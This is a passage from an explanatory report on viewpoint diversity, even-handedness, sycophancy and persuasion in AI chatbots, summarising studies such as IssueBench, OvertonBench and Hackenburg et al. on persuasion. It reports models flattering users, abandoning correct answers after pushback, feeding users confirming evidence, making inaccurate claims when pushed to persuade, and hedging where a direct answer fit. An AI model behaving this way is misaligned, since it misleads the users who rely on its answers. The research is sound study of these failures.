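A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all the questions, with a maximum of 1. To identify the viewpoints, the researchers recruited 1,208 people who matched the American population on age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person took three of 60 questions. They wrote their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well eight models' answers represented it, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants. The researchers grouped people who had voted alike and treated each group as a viewpoint. An answer covered a viewpoint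 if the group rated it at least 4 on average.

One question was whether the government should regulate carbon emissions strictly or let companies emit carbon to grow the economy. Of the 60 people who answered, 49 wanted strict rules, 3 wanted rules balanced against their economic impact, and 8 wanted no regulation. OpenAI's o4-mini satisfied only the 49, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick satisfied only the 3, so each scored 1/3 for satisfying one of the three groups. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also weight the score by group size, which gives o4-mini 49/60, or 0.82, and Llama 4 Maverick 3/60, or 0.05. The unweighted score corresponds to equal shares in the sentence example, and the weighted score corresponds to public opinion.

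Across all 60 questions, the unweighted scores ran from 0.351 for Google's Gemma 3 27B to 0.417 for DeepSeek V3. On the 15 political questions they were lower, from 0.220 for DeepSeek V3 to 0.360. Even if a viewpoint counted as covered whenever any of the eight models represented it, the score would be only 0.69. On the weighted score, a model that satisfied just the largest group on every question would get 0.524, and only DeepSeek V3 scored higher. Developers have since replaced all eight models.

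About 60 people answered each question, so the result for a viewpoint may depend on only three people's ratings. Omitting a position that nobody in the sample held does not lower a model's score. The ratings for each view also came from people who already held it. They are a good test of whether an answer describes the view in terms its supporters recognise, but access matters most to people who do not hold the view yet.

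Participants may also have given low ratings to answers that described their view fairly and then described others. For this reason, *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), which trains models to cover more viewpoints, changes the automated judge's instructions so that a view counts as represented if it appears within a broader answer. The paper presents this as an adjusted setting, so its scores are not directly comparable with the original ones.

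A model can raise its coverage by listing more views, including some that hardly anyone holds. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore pairs coverage with *validity*, the share of the views in an answer that people support or consider defensible. An answer that gives the three positions on electoral reform and adds three invented ones has a coverage of 3/3 and a validity of 3/6. Invented views are a realistic worry, since *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark built from online debates, finds that models overestimate how many distinct viewpoints a set of arguments contains.

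Mentioning every topic is also easier than conveying every viewpoint. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 wrote book reviews while imitating different kinds of reader. Its reviews covered 98% of the topics human reviewers had raised, but Gemini and the other models tested all did considerably worse at covering the reviewers' overall perspectives.

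### Which side models take when nobody asks them to

People also come across viewpoints when they ask a chatbot to write something for them. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) combined 3,916 templates taken from real requests, such as "write a blog about", with 212 political issues in neutral, positive and negative wording. This gave 2.49 million prompts. They ran eight models from late 2024 five times on each of 636,000 of these prompts. One of the eight, Llama-3.1 70B, then classified every response, including its own, on a scale from 1 (only in favour) to 5 (only against), with 3 for neutral or mixed responses.

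With neutral wording, at least half of GPT-4o-mini's responses fell in the same category on 180 of the 212 issues. The usual response was neutral on 69 of these, including the ethics of abortion, and took a side on the other 111. Some of this is desirable, because 25 of the 212 issues concern crimes or hateful ideologies, such as domestic violence and fascism. But the model also usually took a side on at least 86 other issues, including contested ones such as gender-inclusive language, which it consistently favoured.

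Users who wanted a different view could usually get one by asking, but only if they already knew that the view existed. GPT-4o-mini wrote consistently positive texts on 167 issues when the prompt was positive and consistently negative ones on 197 when it was negative. The more strongly the model favoured one side by default, though, the harder it was to make it argue for the other.

Switching to another chatbot would not have exposed users to a much different mix of viewpoints. Röttger and colleagues compared how each pair of models distributed their responses over the categories, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different), and no pair differed by more than 0.02 on average. The clearest exceptions concerned Chinese politics. Qwen, from a Chinese developer, was often neutral about internet restrictions in China, while the other models were negative.

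The researchers could compare the models with American voters on 20 of the issues. They scored each group's position on an issue as the share in favor minus the share against, which gives a scale from −1 to 1. The models were on average about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans. The exact figures mean little, because the voters were volunteers on a website and 20 issues may not represent American politics, but such a large difference between the two distances is unlikely to be due to chance. Its cause is less clear. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which models trained to be truthful leaned left, so the lean may come from general training aims such as truthfulness rather than from any wish to help a party.

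### Whether opposing users get equal help

Anthropic's evaluation pairs requests from opposite sides, such as an essay praising Democratic healthcare policy and one praising Republican healthcare policy. It used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses. A pair counts as even-handed if both responses are similarly helpful and thorough, with evidence of similar strength. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other scores badly.

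Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The comparison was not quite equal because GPT-5 and Gemini ran without the standing instructions given to the other models, and Anthropic has found that such instructions can make an appreciable difference. Claude also graded both its own responses and its competitors'. GPT-5 agreed with Claude's verdicts on individual pairs of responses 92% of the time, which is reassuring, though both graders could make the same mistake. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

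A chatbot can score high on even-handedness without exposing users to opposing arguments. For example, it could write an excellent essay in favour of ranked-choice voting for a supporter and an equally good essay against it for an opponent, with neither essay mentioning the other side. Anthropic separately measured how often models acknowledged opposing views. Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of its responses, Sonnet 4.5 in 35%, Grok 4 in 34% and Llama 4 in 31%. In the system card for the later Claude Opus 4.8, a document describing the model's safety tests, Anthropic reports that it acknowledges opposing perspectives substantially more often than Opus 4.7 did. A low figure is not always a fault, because someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not want the other side in it.

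OpenAI's evaluation comes closer to measuring access because it tests for *asymmetric coverage*, which means emphasising one perspective or omitting others when several are legitimate and the user did not ask for only one. It also tests for four other kinds of bias: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, and refusing without good reason to discuss politics. GPT-5 grades each response from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. Among the older models, o3 scored up to 0.138 and GPT-4o up to 0.107, while GPT-5 scored about 30% lower. Asymmetric coverage was among the three most common kinds of bias.

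OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics, so the estimate doesn't measure how often a user who asks about a referendum gets a one-sided answer.

### Whether neutrality is possible

Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and they argue that no AI system can achieve it. Their theoretical case has four main parts:

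- Neutrality itself depends on values, such as tolerance and civility, that not everyone shares.
- There is no neutral midpoint, because moderate views are political positions too.
- Saying nothing favours whichever side is already stronger.
- Nobody can establish that a choice was neutral, because its effects are uncertain and people's intentions are hidden.

The people who write and select a model's training data have leanings of their own. A model's answers also vary at random, so one that is neutral on average may still be biased in the only conversation a particular user has.

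The argument from values doesn't rule out neutrality. A chatbot committed to tolerance can still be neutral between yes and no on a question, just as a football referee committed to the rules can be neutral between the teams. Fisher and colleagues accept that this limited kind of neutrality may be possible. The argument about midpoints applies to a chatbot that presents one moderate opinion as if it were no opinion, but not to one that sets out several opinions. A choice can also be neutral even if nobody can verify that it was.

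A chatbot that refuses to discuss the referendum can still affect the result. If undecided voters tend to vote no, its silence helps the no campaign. But this shows only that neutral effects are impossible. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) notes that the philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, aim and effect, and thought only neutrality of effect was plainly impossible. A balanced conversation may well move more people one way than the other and still meet a procedural standard.

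The sentence example supports Fisher and colleagues' conclusion better than most of their own arguments do. A single division of the 30 sentences can match public opinion, expert opinion and equal shares only if the public and the experts both split evenly among the three positions. Otherwise, every division departs from at least one of these standards, and someone who prefers that standard can call the division biased.

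Following Joseph Raz, Fisher and colleagues argue that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and they propose eight ways to approximate it. The table applies these to the referendum and outlines how they might affect access to representative viewpoints.

| Approximation | What the chatbot or developer does | What it does for access |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declines to discuss the referendum | The user meets no viewpoint |
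| Avoidance | Explains how officials count ballots and stops there | Some facts, no arguments |
| Reasonable pluralism | Sets out every reasonable position | Good, if the selection is good |
| Output transparency | Takes a side and labels the answer as biased | The user knows something is missing, but not what |
| Uniform neutrality | Gives everyone the same kind of answer | None by itself, since the same answer can be one-sided for everyone |
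| Reflective neutrality | Mirrors each user's own leaning | Poor, as in the agreeable conversation |
| System transparency | Publishes the model's general leanings | Helps users who read the documentation and look elsewhere |
| Neutrality through diversity | Lets users choose among chatbots with different leanings | Works if the chatbots really differ and users consult several |

The eight approximations of neutrality have different goals, some of which conflict. Refusing to answer is the opposite of setting out every position, and mirroring each user conflicts with treating all users alike. A developer therefore has to choose which kind of neutrality to pursue, and calling them all approximations hides that choice. Reasonable pluralism is the only one that directly gives the arguments to someone who asks a chatbot to explain a proposal. Relying on diversity among models looked weak on the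 IssueBench results, because the models were so alike.

Fisher and colleagues also tested which of the output-level techniques existing models used. When asked for opinions on political questions, GPT-4o gave a pluralistic answer 99.3% of the time, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side in about 21% of its answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave pluralistic answers to 68.8% of questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, for which the researchers thought a direct answer was appropriate. False balance can therefore result from caution as well as ignorance. GPT-4o classified the answers, and when two people checked a small sample, agreement was 75%.

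The 99.3% is much less impressive given the OvertonBench results, where GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, covered about 27% of the viewpoints on political questions. The models and questions differ, but presenting more than one view is evidently far easier than presenting views in a way their holders recognise as their own. The task also seems to matter, since GPT-4o-mini often took sides when Röttger and colleagues asked it for an essay or a blog post.

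A model that seems neutral may cover fewer viewpoints. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that models people judged less politically slanted tended to have lower OvertonScores (a correlation of −0.41). *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) treats this as proof that covering many viewpoints is different from giving safe, centrist answers. The distinction is sound, but with only seven models, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance.

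Pluralistic answers can also be impractically long. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found six distinct viewpoints on gun control, so an answer that gave each one ten sentences would be 60 sentences long, more than many people would read. A chatbot could instead give each viewpoint two sentences and let the user choose which to explore. But a user who explores only the familiar one will learn little about the others beyond the fact that they exist.

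## Engagement with opposing arguments

A chatbot that fairly summarizes the case against ranked-choice voting *exposes* the user to an opposing argument, even if the user gives it no thought. The user *engages* with the argument by considering it and answering it, either by finding a fault in it or by conceding part of it. In the balanced conversation, the user engaged by weighing the harder ballot and slower count against the freedom to back a minor candidate. Someone else could have skipped the drawbacks in the same reply and still moved the same two points.

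John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people who know only their own side of a case know little even about that side, because they cannot say why the other side is wrong. He thought they should hear opposing arguments from people who believe them and defend them as well as they can, not just from their own teachers with refutations attached, because this was the only way to hear the arguments in their most persuasive form.

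People disagree about whether chatbots believe anything. If Mill's point is only that believers argue harder, a chatbot that argued equally hard would do just as well. But meeting a believer also shows that a sensible person can hold the view, which a chatbot's argument doesn't show.

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber give a psychological reason for seeking out opponents. They think human reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with other people. People tend to accept the first adequate reason they find for their own view, but they are much more demanding about other people's reasons. They therefore reason better with someone who disagrees, since each side checks the other's arguments. Mercier and Sperber cite a logic puzzle that about one person in ten solves alone but most groups solve after discussion. This is an easier case than a question like electoral reform, because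 one member can demonstrate the puzzle's answer to the rest.

### Scoring engagement in forums

Researchers cannot see whether participants in a forum are thinking about an argument, but they can score what participants say. The best-known method is the Discourse Quality Index, which Marco Steenbergen and colleagues published in 2003 and based on Habermas's account of discourse. For each speech that makes a demand (a proposal about what people should or should not do), coders record whether anyone interrupted the speaker, how well the speaker justified the demand, whether the justification appealed to the common good, how much respect the speaker showed, and whether the speaker offered a compromise.

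Justification scores run from 0, for no reason, to 3, for at least two reasons that the speaker explicitly connects to the demand. Another scale, for counterarguments, comes closest to measuring engagement. The invented replies below all answer someone who said that a ranked ballot is harder to fill in.

| Score | Treatment of the counterargument | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ignores it | "Ranked-choice voting lets people back minor candidates." |
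| 1 | Mentions it but belittles it | "Anyone who can count to three can manage the ballot." |
| 2 | Mentions it neutrally | "Some voters do find the ballot harder." |
| 3 | Acknowledges its value | "The harder ballot is a real cost, and we would have to help people with it." |

In a conversation with a chatbot, coders would have to score the chatbot and the user separately. A balanced chatbot might score 3 throughout while the user types only "thanks, go on". The chatbot's score would then show that the user had seen the opposing view presented respectfully, but not whether the user had considered it.

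A low score for the user would also be inconclusive, because people can think without speaking. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) analysed an online deliberative poll at 38 American colleges and universities. On average, 28% of a group said nothing about a given proposal, but their opinions still tended to move in the direction the speakers had supported.

### Why chatbots agree with users

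Sycophancy is the most characteristic way chatbots fail to engage with opposing arguments. It comes partly from training on people's choices between answers, because people often prefer the answer that agrees with them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites tests on medical and mathematical questions in which models behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of cases. In 14.7%, a model abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one after the user disagreed.

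Batista and Griffiths show that an agreeable chatbot can harden an opinion even if the user reasons flawlessly. Suppose the user already knows d₀ and then learns the considerations d₁ to dₙ. They should update their belief in a hypothesis h by

p(h | d₀, …, dₙ) ∝ p(h | d₀) × p(d₁ | h) × … × p(dₙ | h).

This rule leads towards the truth if the considerations are a fair sample of those that exist. But an agreeable chatbot selects ones that fit the hypothesis the user has just stated, and the user then counts them as independent evidence for it.

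Some invented figures show how strong the effect can be. Suppose 70% of the considerations about ranked-choice voting would favour it if it were a good reform, and 30% if it were a bad one. A user who thinks it 60% likely to be good says that it sounds fairer. The agreeable chatbot offers ten considerations in the proportion this leaning predicts, seven for and three against. Each favourable one multiplies the user's odds by 7/3 and each unfavourable one by 3/7, so the odds rise from 1.5 to

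1.5 × (7/3)⁷ × (3/7)³ = 1.5 × (7/3)⁴ ≈ 44,

or a probability of about 98%. A user who began 60% sure that the reform was bad would hear seven considerations against it and end up 98% sure of that. Both users heard opposing arguments, so a test of exposure might pass both conversations. Yet the balance of considerations told them only what they themselves had said at the start. Had they known how the chatbot chose its material, neither should have moved.

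### Whether agreement makes people more certain

Batista and Griffiths tested their analysis on 557 people with a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, they stated a guess and how sure they were of it, and a GPT-5.1 chatbot gave them new sequences. If someone guessed "increases by two", the chatbot might offer 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the real rule.

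When the chatbot behaved as it ordinarily does, 5.9% of participants found the rule, compared with 29.5% when it showed sequences from a fixed random list. The ordinary chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as one instructed to confirm their guesses. Flattery doesn't seem to have been necessary for these effects. When the chatbot was told to praise participants' thinking, but not which sequences to choose, 11.8% found the rule, which was no worse than with the ordinary chatbot.

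The most extensive experiment on decisions, however, found that a sycophantic chatbot brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, which included investing money, sharing it with a stranger and judging public policies. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either talked to the chatbot or went straight to their decision. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it, but talking to it still narrowed the gap between opposing participants by 0.22 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82.3% expected the gap to widen.

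This is probably because even a biased selection contained considerations that participants had missed. The chatbot also made decisions more accurate on tasks with a right answer. But a sycophantic version, instructed to be more agreeable, had a much weaker moderating effect and left people about as far apart as those who had talked to no chatbot.

Confidence rose in this experiment too, by 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations. Greater certainty after a conversation is therefore not enough to tell whether someone's answers improved, since it came with fewer correct answers in the number puzzle but better answers in the tasks with right answers.

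According to Batista and Griffiths, Rathje and colleagues found in 2025 that short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's political attitudes more extreme and more certain, and led them to rate themselves as more intelligent. But Conlon and Schwardmann point out that ordinary models had no effect on attitudes in that research, which covered four highly polarised issues. The effects came from models instructed to be sycophantic.

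The agreeable ranked-choice chatbot resembles those specially instructed models. An ordinary chatbot told that ranked-choice voting "sounds fairer" would probably agree, and then mention that counting the votes takes longer. That could be enough to keep a user's first leaning from becoming a firm opinion, at least if the user had not already thought of the delay.

### Flattery and persuasion in spoken conversation

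A chatbot can flatter users while arguing against them. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, separated the position a model takes from the way it treats the user. They asked 616 people in the United Kingdom to rate feminism from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far). Most then spoke aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group recorded their own views. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 for being too sycophantic, and has since retired the model.

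The researchers assigned the model one of the two positions or none, and never instructed it to persuade. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, coded the transcripts, and its codes matched a human coder's about 92% of the time. Negative shifts in the table are towards "not far enough".

| Position given to the model | Shift relative to control | Model introduced evidence | Model addressed the user's reasons | Model was sycophantic |
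|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not far enough | −0.96 | 98% | 84.8% | 87.4% |
| None | −0.37 | 73% | 74.4% | 98.2% |
| Too far | +0.38 | 88% | 51.8% | 86.9% |

GPT-4o moved users in one direction on average even when it had not been assigned a position, which a model that only echoed its users would not have done. The shift in that condition was also larger among people who initially disagreed with the direction in which the model leaned. Frantzi and colleagues found no association between sycophancy and opinion change, but sycophancy was associated with a stronger feeling among users that the model was on their side and with higher ratings of its persuasiveness.

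This is weak evidence that sycophancy has no effect on opinions. Nearly every conversation counted as sycophantic, so there were few others to compare them with, and the researchers did not assign sycophancy at random. Their definition was also broad enough to include conversations in which the model disagreed but softened every challenge until the user's position was effectively uncontested.

When the model had to argue that feminism had gone too far, it addressed the reasons of 91.7% of users who agreed with that position and only 24.5% of those who did not. Otherwise, it tended to hedge or change the subject. It therefore seldom gave serious opposition to the users who most needed it, which is the fault Mill expected in advocates who do not believe their case. The model's training may have caused this, or good arguments for the position may be harder to find, as Frantzi and colleagues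 acknowledge. Their study covered only one model and one topic, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

### Whether users respond to reasons

The case for engagement assumes that arguments change people's minds because people recognize how strong the arguments are. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) tested this assumption with everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns that it would sell for $300 online. In the third study, 663 people answered a dilemma on a scale from −50 (selfish) to 50 (altruistic) and talked to a chatbot about other matters, and then the chatbot advised them to choose the selfish option.

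One group got advice with good reasons, such as what the extra $100 could pay for. A second group got the recommendation without reasons, followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma. The third group got advice with absurd reasons, which were that laptops become sentient and resent being sold cheaply, and that fortune-telling squirrels approve of the higher price.

People in the first two groups moved towards the advice, and Landes and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups. People given the absurd advice moved 6.9 points away from it, but the researchers had not predicted this and treat it cautiously. They conclude that people follow a "seems good enough" rule of thumb, checking advice for obvious faults and, if they find none, deferring to the recommendation without weighing the reasons.

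The chatbot's record did not affect whether people followed its advice either. In the second study, some participants first saw it give useless advice, such as daily interpretive dance for a team whose members were not doing their share. They trusted it less than other participants did but were just as likely to follow its later advice.

If this is right, it poses a problem for the idea of rational persuasion. Mitchell and Douglas's definition requires people to adopt an attitude because they recognise the reasons for it. A transcript full of good arguments cannot show that this happened if the user's opinion would have changed as much without them. The user in the balanced conversation may have read the arguments on both sides, noticed nothing silly and adopted whichever view the chatbot seemed to prefer.

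The result may not extend that far. The bare recommendation in effect included a reason, because the restated dilemma mentioned the higher price, which is the main reason for selling online. Good reasons may have added little because the participants could already see them. The figures are also consistent with a small effect. The first two groups together moved 8.4 points and the second group alone moved 6.9, so the first group, which received good reasons, must have moved about 10. The study was too small to reliably detect a difference of about 3 points. Referendum questions may also differ, because many voters have never heard that ballots can drop out of the count.

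Other studies of persuasion also have mixed results. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, scored a chatbot's messages for appeals to logic, emotion and authority. More logical messages were not clearly more persuasive, either among their own 32 participants or in 750 debates from earlier research. In the online poll at American colleges, by contrast, Goyal and colleagues found that groups moved further towards a position when speakers supported it, and that this link was stronger when the speakers justified what they said. Whether a point was new to the group made no detectable difference. But the study counted a statement as justified if it included examples or anecdotes, even ones that proved nothing, which is a much looser test than the Discourse Quality Index.

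### Changes in who agrees with whom

Goyal and colleagues also propose a way to look for reconsideration in survey answers alone, which they call *opinion mixing*. If everyone's opinion moves by the same amount, or everyone drifts towards the middle, people keep their relative positions, and conformity could explain the result. If some sceptics become supporters while some supporters become sceptics, it is more plausible that individuals have reconsidered.

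The measure is Kendall's τ (tau), which compares every possible pair of participants:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs.

It is 1 if nobody has changed places, and lower values mean more mixing. The table gives five invented participants' support for ranked-choice voting on a scale from 0 to 10, with three possible results of a discussion.

| Participant | Before | Everyone moves up | Everyone moves to the middle | Opinions mix |
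|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Cara | 5 | 6 | 5 | 10 |
| Dev | 7 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Eve | 9 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| **τ** | | **1** | **1** | **0.2** |

Five people form ten pairs. In the last column, four pairs have swapped order (Ana and Ben, Ana and Dev, Cara and Dev, Cara and Eve) and six have not, so τ = (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2. The group's answers in that column are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, the same as when everyone moves up by one point, so a reader given only the average and spread could not distinguish the two discussions.

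Goyal and colleagues applied the measure to two large online deliberative polls about technology policy. In the first, with 6,342 participants in 32 countries, the median τ was 0.248, compared with 0.296 in a control group that only answered the two surveys. On 69 of 71 questions, mixing was greater among those who deliberated than in the control group. The second poll gave a similar result, with a median of 0.327 for those who deliberated and 0.385 for the control group.

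The difference is consistent but small. About 35% of pairs swapped places without deliberation (τ = 0.296), compared with about 38% with it (τ = 0.248). Most of the mixing therefore has other causes, such as people answering carelessly or using the scale differently the second time. Even people who answered both surveys at random, without any reasoning, would produce a lot of mixing.

A high τ also doesn't show that people failed to think. If all five participants learned that the count would take a week longer, each might sensibly lower their support by one point, which would leave their order unchanged. A chatbot could also produce a low τ by arguing for the reform with half its users and against it with the other half, and the users' own judgement might have little to do with the change. The measure is better at detecting the agreeable chatbot, which would push Ana towards 0 and Eve towards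 10 and leave everyone in the same order.

### Chatbots that disagree or ask questions

An obvious remedy for sycophancy is to tell a chatbot to argue the other side. Moore and colleagues had GPT-5 argue against each participant's position and asked participants to rate their opinion again after each of its messages. About half hardly changed their ratings. The others changed theirs a lot early on, then gradually moved partway back. The early change could mean that a good objection persuaded them, or that they conceded a point before thinking about it. The later reversal fits the second explanation slightly better. A survey taken only before and after the conversation would have missed this pattern.

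In a 2001 study of groups of people, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that someone who sincerely disagreed stimulated more original thinking than someone assigned to play devil's advocate. This supports Mill's preference for hearing arguments from people who believe them, though it is unclear whether a chatbot would seem more like a sincere dissenter or a devil's advocate to a user who didn't know its instructions.

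Some philosophers would rather have AI advisers question people, as Socrates did, than tell them what to think, and Landes and colleagues mention such proposals for moral advice. A question can lead users to reason for themselves instead of receiving a ready-made argument. For example, an AI could ask a supporter of ranked-choice voting, "What would you tell a voter whose ballot dropped out before the final round?" The supporter would have to answer an objection, and researchers could score the reply. But a leading question such as "Don't you think voting should be simple?" only steers the user toward a particular answer. Frantzi and colleagues found that GPT-4o asked leading questions more often when it argued that feminism had gone too far than when it argued the opposite. An instruction to ask questions would therefore have to specify which kind.

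The number puzzle suggests a different remedy, which is to choose material without regard to what the user has said. When Batista and Griffiths told the chatbot to contradict participants' guesses, 14.1% found the rule, more than twice as many as with its ordinary behaviour but only half as many as with the random list. More people dropped out before the end with the random list, which may have inflated its result. A chatbot that always contradicts users still chooses its material according to what they have said, just as an agreeable one does, whereas the random list took no account of their guesses. If a user remarks that ranked-choice voting sounds fairer, a chatbot following this approach would offer the same considerations as if the user had called the system complicated.

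## Truthfulness and selective truth

In the number puzzle, a chatbot could mislead people with sequences that did follow the rule. A chatbot can also mislead a voter without saying anything false, so truthfulness must involve more than making true statements. People use "truthfulness" to mean at least four different demands, and a conversation can meet some of them but not others.

| Demand | What it requires | Example of a failure |
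|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Each factual statement is true | The chatbot repeats a wrong figure from a normally reliable source |
| Calibration | The chatbot sounds as sure as the evidence allows, and no surer | It says flatly that turnout will rise, on the strength of one small study, and turnout happens to rise |
| Fair selection | The statements together do not support a conclusion that the full evidence does not | The one-sided conversation |
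| Better-informed listener | The user's beliefs are more accurate afterwards | The account is accurate and balanced but so technical that the user misunderstands it |

A fact-checker can assess accuracy one sentence at a time. Fair selection is harder to assess because it also depends on what the chatbot left out. A procedural standard can require that users end up better informed, even though that is a result, because the requirement concerns what they know and not which side they take. People who will vote differently in a referendum can agree that a user should come away knowing how officials count the ballots.

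### Why true statements are not enough

As the example of the agreeable chatbot showed, biased selection can mislead even someone who follows Bayes' rule perfectly. The same arithmetic shows how far true statements alone can shift a user's belief. Suppose the user wants to know whether ranked-choice voting would raise turnout in their state. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds that it would by a *likelihood ratio*, the probability of that evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. This assumes the pieces are independent of one another given the truth or falsity of the claim.

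The user starts at even odds, and ten equally strong pieces of evidence exist. Five double the odds and five halve them. A user who hears all ten ends up at

1 × 2⁵ × (1/2)⁵ = 1,

which is 50%, exactly where they began. A user who hears only the five favourable pieces, and takes them to be all there is, ends up at 2⁵ = 32 to 1, or about 97%. Hearing only the five unfavourable pieces would have left the same user at about 3%. Whoever picks the evidence can therefore produce either conclusion without a single false statement.

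Now suppose the user knows that ten pieces exist and that the chatbot has shown every favourable one and nothing else. The five missing pieces must be unfavourable, so the user can multiply the odds of 32 to 1 by (1/2)⁵ and return to 50%. This correction requires knowing how many pieces there are. If there were only seven, the correct odds would be 8 to 1, or 89%, and if there were fifteen they would be 1 to 32, or 3%. Users who are warned only that a chatbot argues for one side know to adjust their opinion, but not by how much.

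The user of the one-sided chatbot cannot make this correction, and finishes at 97% even though every statement they heard was true. If a chatbot instead presents all ten real pieces of evidence and adds a made-up study that also doubles the odds, its user finishes at 2 to 1, or 67%, so the one lie misleads them much less than the five omissions mislead the first user.

Inventing evidence is still at least as serious a fault as selecting it, because invented evidence can be as strong as the inventor likes, while selection is limited to what exists. A fake study convincing enough to multiply the odds by 32 would do as much damage as the five omissions. Users who know enough about the selection can allow for it by reasoning, but they can only discover an invented study by checking.

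### Persuading with large amounts of information

Instructing a chatbot to persuade people affects both how many claims it makes and how accurate they are. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant talked to one of 19 language models instructed to argue for one of 707 political stances. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers measured changes in opinion against a control group.

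The researchers varied the models' size, training and the strategy in their instructions. The eight sets of instructions included ones to tell stories, to appeal to the user's moral values and to concentrate on facts and evidence. A model with web search then scored the accuracy of 466,769 claims. Its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample that both had scored.

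| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | 12.5 points fewer accurate claims |
| A second model picks the reply it predicts will persuade most (open-source models) | +2.32 | 2.2 points fewer accurate claims |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with "be as persuasive as you can" | +2.29 | For the March GPT-4o, 62% of claims accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions |
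| Ten times as much computing power in training | +1.59 | Larger models more accurate, if their later training was the same |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations (open-source models) | +0.26, not significant | 4.9 points more accurate claims |

Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people worry about, added only 0.43 points to the shift in opinion. Across all the experiments, 81% of claims were accurate. But when the researchers combined the most persuasive settings, they estimated a shift of 15.9 points, with about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

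More persuasive models were not always less accurate, as the result for model size shows. More consistently, whatever increased the number of claims also increased persuasion. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions.

Dense factual claims could persuade whether or not they are true because users can't check them during the conversation. Each claim moves a user according to the likelihood ratio the user assigns it, so a plausible falsehood has the same effect as a truth that sounds equally strong, and the effect compounds with each added claim. Users may also treat the number of claims as a sign of expertise, so someone who can't assess any of 25 claims may still conclude that the source knows the subject. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving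 some people many claims that bear on the question and others just as many that do not.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the inaccuracy is more likely to be a by-product of persuasion than its cause. When they told one model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive. This is weak evidence, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. They also found no sign that inaccurate claims were more persuasive after controlling for the total number of claims. The inaccuracy may arise because a model pushed to make 25 claims instead of 10 runs out of well-supported ones.

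### Talking people out of conspiracy theories and into them

Facts can also correct false beliefs. In the experiments reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory described it and their evidence for it in their own words. GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to talk them out of the belief, replied to their particular evidence. Belief fell by about 20%, compared with 1–3% in control groups that discussed something else, and the reduction lasted at least two months. In the first experiment, just over a quarter of those who had discussed their theory fell below the midpoint of the belief scale, so most still believed it, as Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories* notes.

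A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true, one misleading and none false. This is strong evidence that the claims were accurate, but little evidence that the model selected them fairly, since it had instructions to win the argument. One-sided evidence against a theory does little harm, however, if the theory is false. Suppose ten pieces of evidence each change the odds by a factor of two, eight against the theory and two for it. Someone starting at even odds should reject the theory either way, ending at 1 to 64 (1.5%) after hearing all ten or 1 to 256 (0.4%) after hearing only the eight against it.

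The method would be more worrying if it worked equally well for falsehoods. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this on 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true. The first three experiments used GPT-4o.

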